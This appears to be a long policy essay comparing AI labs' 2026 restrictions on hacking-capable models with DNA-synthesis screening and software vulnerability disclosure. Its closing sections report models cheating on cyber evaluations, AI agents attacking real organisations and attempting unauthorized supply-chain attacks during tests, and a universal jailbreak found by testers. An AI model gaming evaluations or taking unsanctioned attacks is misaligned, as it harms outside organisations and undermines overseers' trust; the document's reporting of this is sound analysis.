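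In 2010 Tucker expected the market to deal with companies that did not screen. Screening was cheap, so skipping it would not let them cut prices much. Large customers would go elsewhere, and the illicit market was too small to support them. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), Beal and Alexanian argued in a 2025 paper that companies that skip screening can undercut responsible ones on price and speed. Tucker and the 2025 paper could both have been right when they were writing, because the price of synthetic DNA has fallen a great deal since 2009 while an expert's time has not become cheaper. The same review now takes a larger share of an order's price.

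An industry executive wrote in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that synthetic DNA providers, unlike most companies, ask the government to regulate them. The article calls for national standards, oversight and penalties. A company that already pays for screening would gain commercially if its competitors had to pay too, but that doesn't make the request a bad one.

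### The influenza researchers who stopped work

Influenza researchers tried a much blunter restraint in 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out some details. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments to give governments and other scientists time to discuss them.

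The pause lasted a year. The board withdrew its objections to revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in 2012. In January 2013 the researchers said that the pause had served its purpose and that work should resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Critics replied that nobody had shown that the benefits of the experiments were worth the risk of an accidental release. When the researchers set a date for stopping, they had not set a test for when it would be safe to start again, so each side could claim that the events of the year supported its position. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this research for three years.

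The DNA companies had an easier problem because they could keep selling nearly everything while they checked a small number of orders. AI labs that hold back a whole model are closer to the influenza researchers' position, and they face the same argument about when to stop.

### What carries over to AI labs

Nearly all the DNA companies already restricted orders, but they disagreed about how to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the same position over access to their models in April 2026. In both industries, the rivals ended up with similar rules but kept separate programs. Maurer thinks competing standards tend to converge because they have to attract the same supporters. The labs may be under similar pressure because they compete for the same security teams.

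Five competing gene-synthesis companies with most of the market met in private, wrote a common screening protocol and announced it together. There is no public record of such a meeting among the AI labs. The DNA case therefore shows that competitors can converge quickly by agreement, but it is weak evidence about whether they would do so without one.

Custompressure also differed between gene synthesis and AI. AstraZeneca wanted suppliers that screened orders, whereas the organizations that lobbied Anthropic in 2026 wanted to get past its restriction themselves. There is little sign of large customers refusing to buy from an AI lab that vets too loosely. If Maurer is right that big buyers keep private standards in place, the labs' restrictions lack an important source of support.

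The largest difference between gene-synthesis companies and AI labs is in what they can check. A DNA order is a fixed sequence, which the supplier can compare with a list of known hazards before shipping. But in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, an IGSC working group explains that ambiguous definitions of risk make it hard even to measure how accurate screening is, and ARI worries that companies will not keep up with AI-designed sequences. Still, suppliers have a list to check against, whereas nobody can list everything a general AI model might help with. Even a specialized model such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind answers questions that its developer never saw in advance.

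DNA companies also have time to review suspicious orders. Only about 1% of the market involved pathogen sequences in 2010, and a customer who expects a package in the mail can wait while a biologist spends two hours on the order. A chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds, and a later request may change the purpose of an earlier one. AI labs can't have an expert review each suspicious request, so they do more of the checking before the conversation starts, by deciding whom to trust. Trusted access programs therefore mostly screen customers, with much weaker screening of their requests.

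Screening DNA orders and restricting access to AI models are both less effective when some suppliers don't take part. A customer whom one DNA company refuses can try another, and Tucker noted that antitrust worries and trade secrets made companies reluctant to warn each other. A person whom OpenAI turns down can apply elsewhere or download an open-weight model. A DNA company that starts screening late can still guard against dangerous orders from then on, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

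Governments have so far treated DNA synthesis and AI differently. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) observes that private companies overwhelmingly control both, and argues that states have had little interest in regulating biological weapons technologies because the weapons have worked poorly on the battlefield. Hacking is different because governments do it themselves and constantly suffer from it. US officials spent more than a decade asking DNA companies to follow voluntary guidance, but they shut off Anthropic's best models three days after release.

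## How did software companies come to agree on disclosing flaws?

Software companies took much longer than the gene-synthesis companies to settle on a common restriction. From the 1990s until 2015, they argued with security researchers and one another about when to tell the public about a dangerous flaw in a program. Most now practice coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maker (the vendor) and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would shorten their deadlines because AI models now find flaws so quickly.

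### Secrecy or full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the vendor. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. Schneier (2001), a cryptographer and founder of a security company, explained that this gave vendors time to fix flaws but no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

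Researchers who lost patience turned to full disclosure, posting what they knew about flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code. This warned users and embarrassed vendors into releasing patches, but it also informed criminals who read the lists.

Schneier pictured the problem as a graph of danger over time. Danger rises as more people learn of a flaw and jumps when someone writes an exploit that unskilled people can run. It falls after a patch comes out, but never to zero, because many users don't install it. Both sides wanted the area under the curve to be small. Supporters of secrecy hoped to keep the curve low, while supporters of full disclosure hoped to bring it down sooner. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how often attackers already know about a flaw and how fast a vendor fixes one that isn't public.

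CERT was the first to compromise. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that CERT would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. It still refused to publish exploits. Luening (2000) reported in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* that CERT had not previously disclosed unpatched flaws, while some well-known bug hunters gave vendors only a few hours' notice. CERT's silence was probably less useful when others were publishing anyway.

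The compromise has lasted. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 45 days, in almost the same words.

### Microsoft's campaign against "information anarchy"

Microsoft argued the opposite a year later, after Code Red, Nimda and other computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response center, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He pointed out that the worms used the same techniques as the published exploits and sometimes the same file names. This is strong evidence that publication helped the people who wrote the worms.

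But Culp also wrote that vendors had released patches for these flaws long before the worms appeared, sometimes by a year, and that few people had installed them. So keeping the flaws secret until a patch was ready would not have stopped these worms. Researchers would have had to withhold the details for much longer, perhaps forever, and Schneier thought vendors would then go back to denying that flaws were real.

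That November, Microsoft and five security companies agreed to leave technical details out of their first public warning about a flaw and to wait 30 days before releasing them. In the meantime, members could share them with law enforcement, one another and clients who had signed confidentiality agreements. In *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, Poulsen (2001) quotes Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, calling the group "an information cartel". Marc Maiffret, whose company had found serious flaws in Microsoft's products, thought its members wanted a commercial advantage. Twenty-five years later, OpenAI's staff objected to Anthropic's selected partners on similar grounds.

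The views of the plan's chief architect, Chris Wysopal, had changed considerably. He had belonged to the L0pht, a hacker group famous for supporting full disclosure, before he joined one of the five security companies. He told Poulsen he wanted the rules for vendors to be as strict as those for researchers.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Schneier agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, and he wanted researchers to warn vendors a few weeks before publishing. But he wanted them to set a date and stick to it. In 2002 Wysopal and a co-author submitted a draft standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, but they withdrew it after participants objected that the subject was outside the group's scope.

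### How Google and Microsoft settled on 90 days

In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google security researcher, published a flaw in Windows XP five days after reporting it to Microsoft. He had failed to get Microsoft to commit to a fix within 60 days. Criminals were soon using the flaw. In July Google's security team defended setting deadlines for fixes and proposed a limit of 60 days for serious flaws.

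Two days later, Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The old term implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, which had offended the researchers Microsoft relied on to report flaws. Microsoft also accepted that a researcher might have to publish before a patch was ready if attacks had begun. But it didn't accept a fixed deadline, so vendors still largely controlled when flaws were disclosed.

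Microsoft had more commercial reasons for deciding to pay for reports. In 2010 it declined to pay researchers for individual flaws, although Google and Mozilla were doing so. In June 2013 it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defenses and up to $11,000 for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer. Katie Moussouris, who led the effort, had noticed that more researchers were selling flaws through brokers, who generally didn't buy flaws in test versions. If Microsoft bought those flaws itself, it could fix them before customers had the product.

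In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any company's widely used software. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it automatically. On January 11, 2015, it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, even though Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response center, wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

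In February, Google relaxed its policy slightly. It added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, and it stopped letting deadlines expire on weekends and holidays. The January flaw would have qualified for the grace period. Google kept the 90-day deadline, and a vendor without a scheduled patch still couldn't stop publication. The compromise let each side keep what mattered most to it, since Microsoft avoided public exposure when a fix was nearly ready and Google could still threaten to publish if vendors ignored its reports.

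The formal international standard contributed little to this agreement. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 29147, its standard on vulnerability disclosure, in February 2014, before Project Zero existed. The standard covers practices the parties already accepted for how vendors receive reports and issue warnings, but it leaves the deadline to the parties.

### Did the deadlines work?

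*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined data from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait is 1/0.01, or 100 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 1/0.025, or 40 days. The study also found that vendors responded faster to more severe flaws and to flaws that CERT had disclosed.

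Vendors probably do patch faster when a flaw becomes public, but early disclosure wasn't random, so the flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest. The study also measured how quickly vendors released patches, not how safe users were. A patch that comes 60 days sooner helps users less if criminals exploit the flaw before it arrives.

Project Zero's own figures are also encouraging. By February 2015 vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws it had reported, 85% of them within 90 days. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But the 85% figure leaves out flaws that vendors had not fixed, and there is no comparison group to show how fast vendors would have fixed flaws without a deadline. Factors other than the deadline were also making vendors better at releasing updates.

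### Glasswing's confidentiality rule

Project Glasswing started with more secrecy than is normal in the industry. Anthropic initially required participants to keep what they found with Mythos confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that participants had asked for this. The company also said, in a statement quoted by the security news site teiss, that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (nondisclosure agreement), but that partners had signed agreements with confidentiality protections.

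The participants understandably didn't want outsiders to hear about flaws in their systems before they had fixed them. But companies share a lot of software, so if a bank found a flaw in a program that hundreds of other companies also used, the same protection could keep it from warning them.

In mid-May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings and tools at their own discretion with other companies, governments, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. The following Monday, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Amodei that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter came too late to have prompted the change, although Computing reported that concern had already been growing. Gottheimer also urged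 OpenAI and other competitors to take a similar approach, according to Quartz.

Anthropic gave way much faster than vendors had in the 1990s. It had less to lose, because most of the flaws were in other people's software. The change also let more people learn what Mythos had found without lifting Anthropic's access restriction on the model.

### How the labs disclose flaws that AI finds

Google's rule is the simplest. Project Zero publishes every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. On November 13, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that this deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The new policy also ends the grace period Google introduced after the quarrel with Microsoft, and the extra time, up to 30 days, that vendors had received since 2021 for users to install the patch. Vendors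 could previously keep the details private for up to 120 days, and from 2028 they will have 30.

On November 16 Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it sends from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer asks for one and is making progress. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. Silvanovich rejects that kind of delay, arguing that attackers can work out a flaw from the patch almost at once, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy.

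OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor hasn't acted diligently. This approach is closer to CERT's practice before 2000 than to Google's, though OpenAI at least reserves the right to publish when a vendor delays.

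| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, falling to 30 by January 2028 | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | None |
| Deadline if attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension | None, but OpenAI may publish without consent |
| Flexibility | Rare exceptions, which Google records publicly | Extensions, and longer timelines for difficult fixes | Case by case |
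| What the public can see before the details | Vendor, product and dates | A coded entry for each flaw, with severity ratings once Anthropic has reported it | No regular record required |

Google and Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for their changes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules assumed people would fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic could hardly have copied Google's policy over a weekend. It could have heard about Google's plans beforehand, since Google consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws, but both companies were also seeing that the old assumptions no longer held.

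Silvanovich argues that minor and serious flaws should have the same deadline because someone is as likely to find one as the other. Anthropic instead gives vendors longer to fix minor flaws. This reduces a problem that vendors had warned Google about, which was that a strict deadline could make them fix a minor flaw reported by Project Zero before a worse one reported by somebody else.

### Is AI breaking the 90-day rule?

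The chance that someone else finds a secret flaw depends on how long it stays secret. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a day. Over 90 days it comes to

1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 9%

If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the total becomes

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

and a 30-day limit would bring it down to about 26%. These daily rates are invented. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery but gave no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether 30 days is better than 45 or 60.

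A shorter deadline helps only if vendors meet it. When they don't, publication reveals to every attacker a flaw that perhaps none of them had found. Maintainers are already struggling with the number of reports. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had flagged almost 38,000 candidate flaws. Project Zero, too, now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

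AI therefore creates reasons both to shorten and to lengthen the usual 90-day deadline, since attackers may find a flaw sooner but maintainers have more flaws waiting to be fixed. Anthropic hopes that AI will also speed up the fixes. The company promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch of reports.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites, show how difficult coordinated disclosure can be. Researchers at the security company Calif found one of them in August using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and security companies to prepare protections before the public announcement. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the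 PHP flaws* that the groups involved almost kept the flaws secret, but the process broke down at release. On October 21 companies around the world rushed to install the patches, and many sites had gone offline as a precaution.

Two months would have been too long under a strict 30-day rule, even with a 14-day extension. Anthropic's policy makes allowances for fixes that affect many projects, and Google could grant an exception, but the case suggests that the most widespread flaws will often need more time. But Wiz's discovery means that criminals could also have found the flaws during those two months.

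*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's five-stage plan for critical flaws, which drew on this experience. Organizations would get early notice depending on their role in protecting others, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can handle sensitive information. The software's maintainers would make the final decision. OpenAI also asked researchers and maintainers how long disclosure windows should be, so it apparently hadn't decided a month before its rivals announced their new deadlines.

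The labs have cooperated more openly on disclosure than on access. In June Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among about 20 founding members of Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that gives critical open-source software a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### A deadline that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether Project Zero keeps its word. Willis (2025) announced that Google would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, so the public knows when to expect the details. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five exceptions in 12 years, all publicly recorded.

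Anthropic uses a more elaborate method, in which it publishes a hash for each flaw, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. Nobody can practically work backward from the code to the description, and changing even one word of the description produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, outsiders can recalculate the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed. They still have to trust Anthropic on some of the dates, which come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it published the hash.

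Outsiders have already used this record to catch a missed deadline. In June the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had failed to publish 10 findings within its 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach the limit within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding serious flaws past the deadline, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed the 90-day limit, which was three times as long as the new one. Anthropic may well have been right to wait, since publishing an unfixed flaw can hurt users. But the public knew that it had waited, and the company had to explain what it would do next.

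None of the three labs' access restrictions has an equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to widen access as their safeguards and checks improved, but neither set a date, so nobody could have said they were late. Applicants have no published deadline for a decision and no public record of how the lab treated similar applicants.

A deadline for access would also work differently, because a lab that restricts its own model could extend the deadline whenever it liked, while a company given a deadline by Project Zero can't extend it on its own. Automatic release at the deadline would also be reckless if the safeguards weren't ready, because a lab can't guarantee that the world's software will be patched by a certain date.

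A lab could more safely set a date for publishing its reasons. When it restricts a model, it could post a hash of the test results behind the decision and promise to reveal them within, say, 90 days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then check whether the lab kept its promise and whether the evidence existed before the restriction.

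## Do the restrictions follow measured danger?

The labs have published many of the test results behind their restrictions, which support part of their explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that were very good at hacking, while Meta did not vet the users of a model that was much worse at it. But measured ability doesn't explain how much access each lab allowed. In April OpenAI sold the public a model that scored close to the one Anthropic was withholding. In June Anthropic sold the public a filtered version of a model that scored about the same as the one it had withheld.

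A lab that restricts a model because it is dangerous should test it before deciding. Labs with similar models and equally good safeguards should impose similar limits. A lab should loosen its limits when its safeguards improve, and it has little reason to vet the users of a weak model. If labs were mainly copying one another, their restrictions would follow rivals' announcements more closely than their own test results.

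### What the tests measure

CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, an AI agent gets a general description of a known flaw and has to reproduce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model reproduced the flaw 83% of the time on a single try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of about 240 flaws.

CyberGym doesn't require an agent to find a flaw without a hint or build an exploit that takes over a machine. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose by about a quarter, while the number of working Firefox exploits rose from two to 181. A lab that relied on CyberGym alone would have missed most of the change that worried Anthropic.

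*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that are closer to a real attack. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, although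 it got stuck on the network's ordinary computers before reaching that equipment.

These ranges are easier to attack than real networks because nobody defends them and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected business networks once someone had given it initial access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

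The scores could also be too low. AISI let each attempt on a range use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. The scores could instead be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the flag may get credit for an attack it couldn't carry out.

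Scoring rules matter almost as much as the tasks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company reports that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated attacks, but a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. Suppose a model succeeds only 10% of the time. Its chance of passing is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

This rule makes sense for a company that wants to know whether an attack is possible at all, since a criminal can also try 16 times. But it makes a model look more reliable than it is, and its results can't be compared directly with AISI's count of successful attempts.

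### Ratings and access

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, including the most severe kind. A model is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them. OpenAI first said Astra might be Critical, then ran more tests and confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that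 OpenAI had paused the model about a month before the release because it triggered the company's safety protocols.

On September 3 OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. From November 5 it made a specialized version, GPT-6 Cyber, available only to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools.

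| Model, 2026 | Evidence of hacking ability | Developer's rating for hacking | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark, April | CyberGym 43.5% | "Moderate or lower" risk | The public |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April | CyberGym 83%; finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | None; the restriction did not come from Anthropic's thresholds | About 50 chosen organizations at first |
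| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April | Finished the same attack in 1 or 2 of 10 attempts | High | The public, with filters; vetted users, with fewer |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | CyberGym 83.8% for Mythos 5 | A high-risk domain that needs extra safeguards | Trusted partners for Mythos 5; the public for Fable 5, with filters |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September | Built exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Critical | The public, with stronger safeguards |
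| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, November | Built exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws | Critical | Approved customers |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, September | Specialized security model | Not a general release | Fairwind partners |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, September and October | Finds and patches critical flaws, according to Google | Assessed against Google's threshold for hacking | Fairwind partners first; the public after 13 days, with guardrails |

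Access doesn't follow the ratings in any simple way. OpenAI released a Critical model to the public in September, but Anthropic had withheld a model that was probably weaker in April. The High rating, one level below Critical, is an even weaker guide to access. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and in May to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its Instant models to get it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). By then, ordinary users were using a High-rated model for everyday questions. OpenAI's ratings determine how strong a model's safeguards must be, and OpenAI decides whether to release the model to the public by judging whether those safeguards are good enough.

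In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which is its safety framework, Anthropic had assessed the model for risks from biological and chemical weapons, misaligned behavior and automated research, but not from hacking, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

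A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* contrasts two readings of the footnote. On the pessimistic reading, the framework failed to stop a dangerous release, so Anthropic had to improvise. On the other, Anthropic limited the model because of one specific threat, and the framework deals with different threats. Either way, a shared threshold can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access, because Anthropic wasn't applying one.

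Anthropic did attribute the decision to what it found in testing, and it began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, six weeks before it announced the restriction. A company can respond to evidence without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no written rule to check the decision against, and they can't predict what the company will do with its next model.

Google's restrictions are harder to match to test results. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for security work and never offered it to the general public, so it may have restricted access because of the model's purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers an assessment of Argon against the company's threshold for hacking, tests of its safeguards and outside testing. The report is dated October, after Google announced the restriction on September 30. Google probably did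 most of the testing before the announcement, since the report runs to more than 90 pages, but the date alone doesn't prove it.

### Why did OpenAI release GPT-5.5 when Anthropic withheld Mythos?

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview came out 16 days apart, and AISI tested both. If the models were equally dangerous and only one lab withheld its model, danger can't fully explain that lab's decision.

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were close. On expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% of first attempts, with a margin of error of 15.9 points, so its score can't be distinguished from Mythos Preview's 73%. On the 32-step attack, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of 10 attempts. About a week later, AISI put the figure at two in 10, according to Axios, compared with three in 10 for Mythos Preview.

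Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, they would tie only about 21% of the time over 10 attempts each, so one would usually look better by chance. They would differ by two or more successes about 43% of the time.

But Anthropic was mainly worried that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them by itself. AISI's network test wasn't designed to measure that ability. The weaknesses in its ranges are common ones, such as unpatched software, reused passwords and badly configured machines.

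OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for roughly that ability and reported a weaker result. In a test called VulnLMP, the model searched widely used, well-protected programs for days, pursuing many lines of investigation at once. It found promising flaws and sometimes gained limited control over a program's memory, which is a building block of an exploit, but it didn't build a complete working attack on any of the programs. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful. It treated the result as evidence against a Critical rating.

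The two companies used different programs, tools and standards of success, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Mythos Preview was the more dangerous model in the respect that mattered most, even though the two looked similar in AISI's tests. The gap on AISI's ranges also grew within weeks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10.

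There is stronger evidence that the labs also disagreed about safeguards. Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. AISI couldn't confirm that the changes worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

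Anthropic held a stricter view at the time. As late as June 2, it wrote that no developer it knew of had built safeguards robust enough for the general release of a Mythos-level model. But it did not object in principle to OpenAI's approach. In the April system card, Anthropic already planned to release models with strong hacking skills to the public, while blocking clearly malicious requests and most of the riskier dual-use ones.

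Disagreement about how well filters work can matter more than disagreement about what a model can do. Suppose two labs agree that releasing either of their models without filters would lead to 100 serious attacks. If the first lab believes its filters would stop 99% of them and the second believes its filters would stop 80%, the first expects one attack and the second expects 20, so the first might release its model while the second restricts access.

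There is some evidence that Anthropic had a higher standard for safeguards than OpenAI, rather than weaker safeguards. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, automated attackers got GPT-5.4 to help with hacking 59% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 32% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Meta competes with both companies and the models tested were the predecessors of the ones in question. But if Anthropic's safeguards were at least as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic still thought they weren't good enough, its standard was higher.

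Anthropic's next release also suggests that the restrictions depended on safeguards. Once Anthropic was satisfied with its filters, it sold the public a model whose underlying hacking ability at least matched Mythos Preview's. That ability had not become less dangerous between April and June. A shortage of computing power or competition from GPT-5.5 could also have affected the timing, but neither would explain why Anthropic gave the public version filters that blocked so much legitimate work.

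So the labs probably differed somewhat over the danger and more over whether safeguards could contain it. Both could have assessed the risk honestly. But other motives could easily have influenced them too, because nobody can measure precisely how well a filter will hold up against attackers who haven't tried yet. A lab that wants to release a model can be optimistic about its filters without contradicting any test result.

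### Can weaker models find the same flaws?

Sceptics argue that Anthropic restricted an ability that was already widely available. They can cite AISLE's tests, in which freely downloadable models detected some of the same flaws once AISLE had picked out the relevant code. They can also cite Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models after the June dispute over Fable 5.

The usual reply is that finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it without help, and Anthropic's Firefox test supports this. The older, weaker model, Opus 4.6, had already found 50 groups of crashes. Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview five attempts per group to turn the crashes into attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

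This result is narrow. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since patched. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Anthropic also ran the test without the browser's sandbox, a layer that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have to get through the sandbox.

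Finding flaws also matters more than the reply implies, because a skilled attacker who gets a list of flaws from a free model can write the exploits himself. The restriction most hinders people who lack that skill. Irregular, a security company that tests models for the labs, judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or a moderately skilled hacker and could sometimes help an expert.

The sceptics' evidence also weakens the case for giving defenders a head start. If a free model can find the flaws, defenders don't need Mythos for that, though a maintainer can still use a working exploit to decide which of a thousand reports to fix first. AISLE's result is therefore a better argument against the April claim that only a few organizations could be trusted with bug-finding than against restricting automated exploitation.

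### What the 2026 break-ins show

Between July and September 2026, AI models broke into real systems while their developers were testing them. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which led to California's lawsuit. Anthropic and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests.

During one of its own routine evaluations, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, so one success can reach many victims. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra also attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

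These incidents make it harder to dismiss the test results as artificial, though they don't show that a model could break into a bank. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so a sceptic could say that success there proves little about the real world. In the incidents, the models got into real systems whose owners hadn't agreed to be attacked and may have been trying to keep intruders out.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of what customers would do. None of them involved a customer using a model to attack someone, so they don't show how many customers would try or how often the filters would stop them. Testers may also receive a version that refuses less than the one on sale, as AISI did for its tests of GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

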